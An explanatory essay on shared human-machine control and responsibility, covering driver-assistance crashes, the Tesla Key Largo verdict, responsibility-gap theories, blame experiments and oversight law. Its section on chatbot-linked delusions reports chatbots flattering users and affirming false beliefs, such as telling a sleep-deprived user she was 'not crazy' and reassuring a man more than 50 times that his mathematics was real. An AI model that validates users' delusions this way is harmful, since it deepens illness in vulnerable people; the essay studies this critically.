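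Over-reliance is the least certain part of these findings because investigators couldn't interview either driver. They inferred it from the drivers' glances and earlier alerts, and in San Antonio also from the driver's familiarity with the system. The inference is reasonable, but people also study navigation screens and drive drunk in cars without automation. Investigators can't tell from the recordings whether these two drivers would have paid more attention if they had been steering.

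### Delusions that grew in chatbot conversations

Some people have developed delusions, or had existing ones worsen, during long conversations with chatbots. In the best-documented cases, someone other than the patient has read the conversation.

Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a case report in 2025 about a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began to use a chatbot and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot first said that it couldn't replace him. As she pressed it, it listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools". It later told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in hospital with the delusion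 that she could communicate with her brother.

She recovered with treatment. About three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medicine and was again sleeping badly, the delusions returned while she was using the chatbot. When a symptom returns after a patient restarts a drug, doctors take that as evidence that the drug caused it. Her relapse is harder to interpret because both times she was also short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis.

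In August 2025, the *New York Times* documented another case from a complete transcript. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the chatbot reassured him each time. He gave up the belief after he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false. A psychiatrist who read parts of the transcript saw signs of mania with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist didn't think he had been psychotic.

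Brooks later sued OpenAI. The transcript shows what he and the chatbot wrote, but his claim that a defective product caused his breakdown is an allegation. Other lawsuits rest on less complete records. In one, the estate of a Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT strengthened her son's paranoid beliefs before he killed her and himself. The son had posted some of the conversations online. They show the chatbot agreeing with him, but they can't show that he would have acted differently if it hadn't.

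The mutual reinforcement that Dohnány and colleagues propose would work through the text of the conversation, because a language model bases each reply on what came before. If a user suggests a strange idea and the model treats it as plausible, that agreement shapes its next reply. The user, who may take the agreement as independent support, then states the idea with more confidence. After many rounds, the conversation contains hundreds of pages in which the user and the model treat the idea as true, and the user may have stopped talking to anyone who would question it. In Glickman and Sharot's bias experiments, people also absorbed a machine's errors over repeated rounds, but those errors were small misjudgements about faces and dots.

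The main objection to blaming chatbots for delusions is that illness may explain both the delusions and the conversations. Someone becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and sees hidden meanings, and will probably talk to a chatbot if one is available. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time, such as radio and television. Coincidence alone would also produce many cases. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, so among a billion chatbot users, about 270,000 would become ill each year even if chatbots had no effect.

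Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. But all 38 were already receiving psychiatric care, and it's impossible to tell from the notes how many would have got worse without using a chatbot.

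Prior vulnerability and reinforcement by a chatbot can both be present in the same case. The logs are good evidence that chatbots supplied arguments, details and reassurance for particular false beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the people would have stayed well without the chatbots. Comparing similar patients who did and didn't use chatbots while their illness was developing would help separate the effects of vulnerability and reinforcement, especially if researchers recorded sleep, drugs and early symptoms before heavy use began.

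### What cases can and cannot establish

A case can show that a failure is possible and trace how it happened. In the Philadelphia case, a single demonstration in a parked car showed that an eye-tracking camera can fail to catch a driver looking at a phone. Investigators can also find a design fault without knowing how often it causes harm. Boeing, for example, didn't need an accident rate to know that MCAS should compare two sensors.

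Accident cases alone can't show how risky a behaviour is. Suppose drivers were distracted in nine out of ten crashes with partial automation. If drivers using the system are distracted 30% of the time, distraction raises the odds of a crash about 21-fold. If they are distracted 90% of the time, the same crashes are no evidence that distraction matters. Investigators would have to measure how often drivers are distracted on ordinary trips to know which is true.

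People and machines also prevent accidents that nobody investigates. The Lion Air crew who flew on the evening before the crash landed safely. In Tempe, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing happened. Investigators probably examined these episodes only because a fatal crash followed each one. There must be many more in which a driver looked up in time or software braked for a driver who didn't, but accident reports can't show how many.

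The count of crashes is incomplete. US rules require carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but only once they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Ford reported 35 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, which could reflect few crashes or poor detection.

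Investigators also depend on companies for much of their evidence. Without Ford's help, the police and the NTSB couldn't have established that BlueCruise was on. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data about the crash. The NTSB has recommended that regulators require cars with partial automation to record how the system was operating and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Those measures would give a better count of crashes, but estimating the risk would also require records of how many miles people drive with the system on and how closely they watch the road while using it.

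## Who is responsible: arguments, blame studies and court cases

Accident investigators look for causes, which is different from assigning blame. US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of suits for damages. Before holding someone responsible for a harm, philosophers and courts usually ask whether the person knew, or should have known, what might happen, and whether they had control over it. Both questions are harder to answer when a person and a machine act at the same time.

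Suppose a driver and a steering motor are both turning the wheel when the car clips a cyclist at the right-hand edge of the lane. The driver is pulling left with 3 newton-metres and the motor is pulling right with 4, so the wheel turns right. The motor's stronger pull suggests that it was at fault, although the driver could have overcome it by pulling a little harder. Perhaps the driver pulled gently because the motor had steered correctly on every earlier bend, in which case the machine influenced the driver's part in the collision. And if the motor began to pull only half a second before the impact, hardly anyone could have responded in time, so the driver's chance to intervene may have been too brief to count as control.

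The driver's impression isn't enough to determine who is responsible. A person can keep a sense of agency even when a machine produces most of a movement, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial often felt that a recommendation the agent had shaped was their own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of liability for damages require only simple causal control, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company can therefore have to pay for a crash even if nobody deserves punishment for it.

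### A phone on the floor and a car that kept steering

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 is a good test case for theories of responsibility, because the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records what the driver and the car were each doing. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. A dashboard message warned him that cruise control would no longer brake. For the next 66 seconds he controlled the speed while the car kept steering, as Tesla had designed it to do.

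Then the driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

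McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He accepted that watching the road was his job, but testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of ownership he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. According to the manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on this road.

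### Whether there is a gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that neither can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict its behavior, even in principle. Society would have to either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that the usual ideas of responsibility don't cover.

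The Key Largo crash doesn't fit this argument well, because nothing in the court's account suggests that the car had learned behaviour its engineers couldn't foresee. The argument would better fit a steering motor that had spent months adjusting its strength to one driver's grip. Its torque on the day of a crash would depend on a history that neither the driver nor the engineers could have predicted.

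Even then, the engineers would have chosen how strong the motor could become, and could have foreseen that some drivers would teach it bad habits. A dog owner can't predict the day the dog will bite, but can still be at fault for leaving the gate open. Matthias is right that nobody can predict the details, but people are often responsible for risks they could foresee only in general terms.

Researchers now apply the term well beyond cars. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay warning that heavy use of AI agents could leave no clear person responsible for fabricated or biased research. The gap there would come from people delegating too much work as well as from machines that learn.

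Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of machine. People ask whether an act reflects on someone's character, whether that person can explain it, and whether others may demand something from them in return. The Key Largo crash may reflect little on any one engineer's character, but the engineers can explain why the car gave no warning, the company can pay, and McGee can answer for being distracted by his phone. People can also correct or restrict the machine itself.

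This shows that people have plenty to do after such a crash, even if no one person meets every condition for blame. That may not satisfy someone who wants to know who did wrong. Matthias and Tigard seem to disagree partly about whether explanation and repair are enough to count as responsibility when no one is at fault.

A third view is that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, considers choices in which every option does some wrong and whoever decides must live with it. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden, if they accept that nobody will be to blame for the result. An example might be a steering system that has a fifth of a second to swerve towards one person or another. McGee faced no such dilemma at Key Largo, because braking would have wronged nobody.

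### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots' control sticks weren't linked, so neither could feel the other's inputs when one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered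 the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid and the stall warning started again.

French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying a computer does. Elish writes that control has spread to other people and machines, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

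Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, but the technicians largely escaped blame. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because investigators had spent months on the fault and traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except their patients' pain. On this account, a moral crumple zone is most likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which an operator can be seen doing the wrong thing.

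McGee was in that position, and Tesla argued that he was to blame. But he is an awkward example, because he had plenty of control. He could have left the phone on the floor, and he had 11 seconds in which a glance at the road would have been enough. Elish's point still applies in a weaker form, because focusing on his mistake could draw attention away from Tesla's decisions to let Autopilot run on that road and to let him keep using it after 23 strikeouts. We can't say that someone has taken more than their share of blame without some idea of what that share was, and Elish offers no way to measure it.

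### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what a person's share of control should consist of. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where governments agreed that people should keep such control without agreeing on what it was. Having a person in the loop isn't enough, because someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control much.

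Their first condition is tracking. The whole system, including its human operators, must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and would have to respond differently if those reasons or the facts were different. They illustrate a failure of this with software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Lane-keeping software that follows painted lines can fail in the same way, by steering along a well-painted lane towards a parked car.

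The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to steer safely at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

Whether the Tesla met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. McGee wanted to go at 62 mph and stay in the lane, and the car did both. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say an automated driving system should also respond to society's reasons, including all the traffic rules. By that standard the car failed, because it detected a stop sign and a pedestrian but carried on. The standard may be too high for a driver-assistance system, which leaves the driver to obey stop signs. The driver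 is part of the whole system, though, and he wasn't responding to the sign either.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone acted in good faith. The Key Largo case looks similar if Tesla's engineers knew what Autopilot couldn't do and regarded the driver as responsible, while McGee accepted responsibility but overestimated the car.

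This gap doesn't depend on machine learning, and better information could close it. But it's not certain that the gap existed, because McGee also testified that he knew the car wouldn't stop for signs and couldn't stop in every situation. If he understood that much, or could easily have found it out, the crash traces back to him. The condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand", and people can disagree about whether an owner's manual puts a driver in that position.

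Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in how designers should apply the framework. The theory leaves some judgements to designers, including which reasons a system must track. The framework is more useful for design than for settling blame afterwards. A carmaker applying it would have to find out whether real drivers can and will do the part assigned to them, and change the car, the road or the training if not.

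### Whom people blame

Psychologists can measure whom people blame, whether or not the blame is deserved. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2020. People read about cars with two drivers, one in charge and one who could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. In some stories the first driver was steering correctly and the second wrongly took over, so only the second made a mistake. In others the first driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

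When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and suggested that governments set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts.

In 2021 Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for their mistakes, even in situations people considered difficult. Those cars had no human partner to share the blame. Together, the two sets of results suggest that people excuse a machine mainly when a person working with it also did something wrong.

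In experiments published in 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people consider how automation affects a driver when they assign blame for a crash. Participants recognised that a driver using partial automation was less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't reduce the blame to match and still blamed the driver most. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Elish's idea, and the results support it.

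Fear of blame can also give people a reason to follow a machine. Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans in 2021 to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If an AI had recommended the standard treatment, people judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. A doctor who fears a lawsuit could reasonably conclude that agreeing with the software is safer, and better displays won't remove this cause of over-reliance.

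All these experiments used short written stories that told people what everyone had done wrong. Jurors spend weeks hearing lawyers dispute that, and they have to decide damages as well as blame. So the experiments are better evidence of how people first react to a news report than of how juries reach verdicts.

### The Tempe operator

The first criminal case over a death caused by a self-driving test car never reached a jury. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. In 2020 they charged the car's operator, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

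Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the operator were possible. Elish wrote about the case while charges were still only a possibility, and noted how early the operator had become the suspect.

The operator neglected her job, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But the NTSB also faulted Uber, and no court weighed the company's decisions against hers. The plea also left open how far a badly designed monitoring job reduces the guilt of the person who does it badly.

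### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Key Largo case did go to a jury, because the victims' side sued Tesla for damages. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the suit before trial, but in June 2025 she dismissed only two of the claims and let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. She reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). The warnings claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, which bears on whether McGee was in a position to understand the system.

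The victims' lawyers had two main theories of defect, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and that it did too little to keep them attentive. Their case was weakest on causation, because their own experts granted that switching Autopilot off wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without it.

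In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If those sums are Tesla's 33% share, the jury put the full loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

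The division of fault fits the pattern that Awad and colleagues found, in which people blamed the person more than the machine when both made mistakes. The punitive damages don't look like the weak reaction they feared, but a single verdict can't confirm or refute their prediction. This jury was also judging Tesla's conduct over several years, not only the car's behaviour at the time of the crash. The trial also covered Tesla's marketing and suggestions that it had deleted crash data.

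It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. The same defect and the same division of blame can therefore cost a carmaker $243 million or nothing, depending on who was hurt. If carmakers respond to what they have to pay, the law gives them a weaker reason to protect inattentive drivers than to protect the people those drivers might hit.

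In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), several business groups side with Tesla. They argue that the jury punished the company for leaving out three features that weren't standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Such braking, they add, might have reacted to imaginary threats and caused other crashes. If adding one safety feature exposes a company to liability for not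 adding more, they say, companies will add fewer. Despite a detailed data log, they also describe McGee as steering with one hand while he searched with the other, whereas in the court's account the car was steering.

The argument about braking is serious, because false alarms are a real drawback and judges should assess a 2019 car by 2019 standards. It is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped motorways and monitored the driver with a camera. That doesn't make these features standard, but it shows that a carmaker could build them. It also takes little to keep a car within a limit that its manual already states.

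Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but the appeals court's reasoning will influence the dozens of similar cases that Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) says are in progress.

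### Deciding before the crash

Courts assign responsibility after someone has been hurt, but legislators have tried to assign it in advance. The simplest way is to draw a sharp line between driving and not driving, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. If the government has authorised a car to drive itself and the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. A government-approved company is responsible for the driving instead. The user has to take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. The government has been planning to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

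Under the Act, a car drives itself only if nobody needs to watch it or the road in order to step in immediately. Anyone who shares the steering with a system and must stay attentive is therefore still the driver, with the ordinary legal duties, however the journey turns out. The Act does not help drivers who have gradually stopped watching because they have grown used to a partly automated car. It does address one source of that problem by making it an offence to market a car in a way that confuses people about whether it can drive itself.

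United Nations Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers systems for which the British Act leaves the driver responsible. It applies to "driver control assistance systems", which both steer and control speed for long periods. The driver remains responsible at all times, but the manufacturer also has duties. It must design the system to detect when a driver has stopped paying attention and to escalate its warnings, avoid misleading drivers about what the system can do, and monitor the system's safety after sale. Later amendments allow some hands-free driving on motorways. The United States isn't part of the agreement behind these rules, so they wouldn't have applied in Key Largo.

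Regulation 171 comes closer to meeting the tracing condition than the British Act does, since it makes the manufacturer responsible for whether the driver can do their job. But it has no rule for dividing the blame if the warnings meet the standard and the driver looks away anyway.

A new European directive also lets people claim compensation for damage from defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. This addresses part of Matthias's worry, because a victim can recover money even if nobody could have predicted what the machine would learn, but it does not settle who is to blame.

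Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, although the EU must take the article into account when it writes new rules for them.

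### When nobody can do the overseeing

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, compared what 41 policies asked of people with the evidence on what people can do in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies call for. He thinks such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person can be blamed when the algorithm fails.

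The experiments on automation bias give Green considerable support. Training hasn't reliably prevented the bias, and McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road, so it's doubtful that making overseers aware of the bias will achieve much.

Defenders of oversight rules can answer that Article 14 puts a duty on the system's maker as well as on the person watching it. A system that people can't oversee effectively fails the legal test, even if someone is assigned to oversee it. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) propose that an effective overseer needs enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions for the role. By that standard, the Tempe operator lacked important facts about what the software was doing, whatever her own failings. Oversight can also be useful. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller approval prompts more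 than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved.

Whether this reply works depends on what regulators accept as proof. If a maker can satisfy Article 14 with a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, Green's objection still holds. It would be much weaker if the maker had to plant errors, let ordinary users work with the system for several weeks, and report how many errors they caught. Green himself proposes a similar requirement, under which agencies would produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review. Some systems would fail, and their owners would have to redesign them, limit where people can use them, or do without them.
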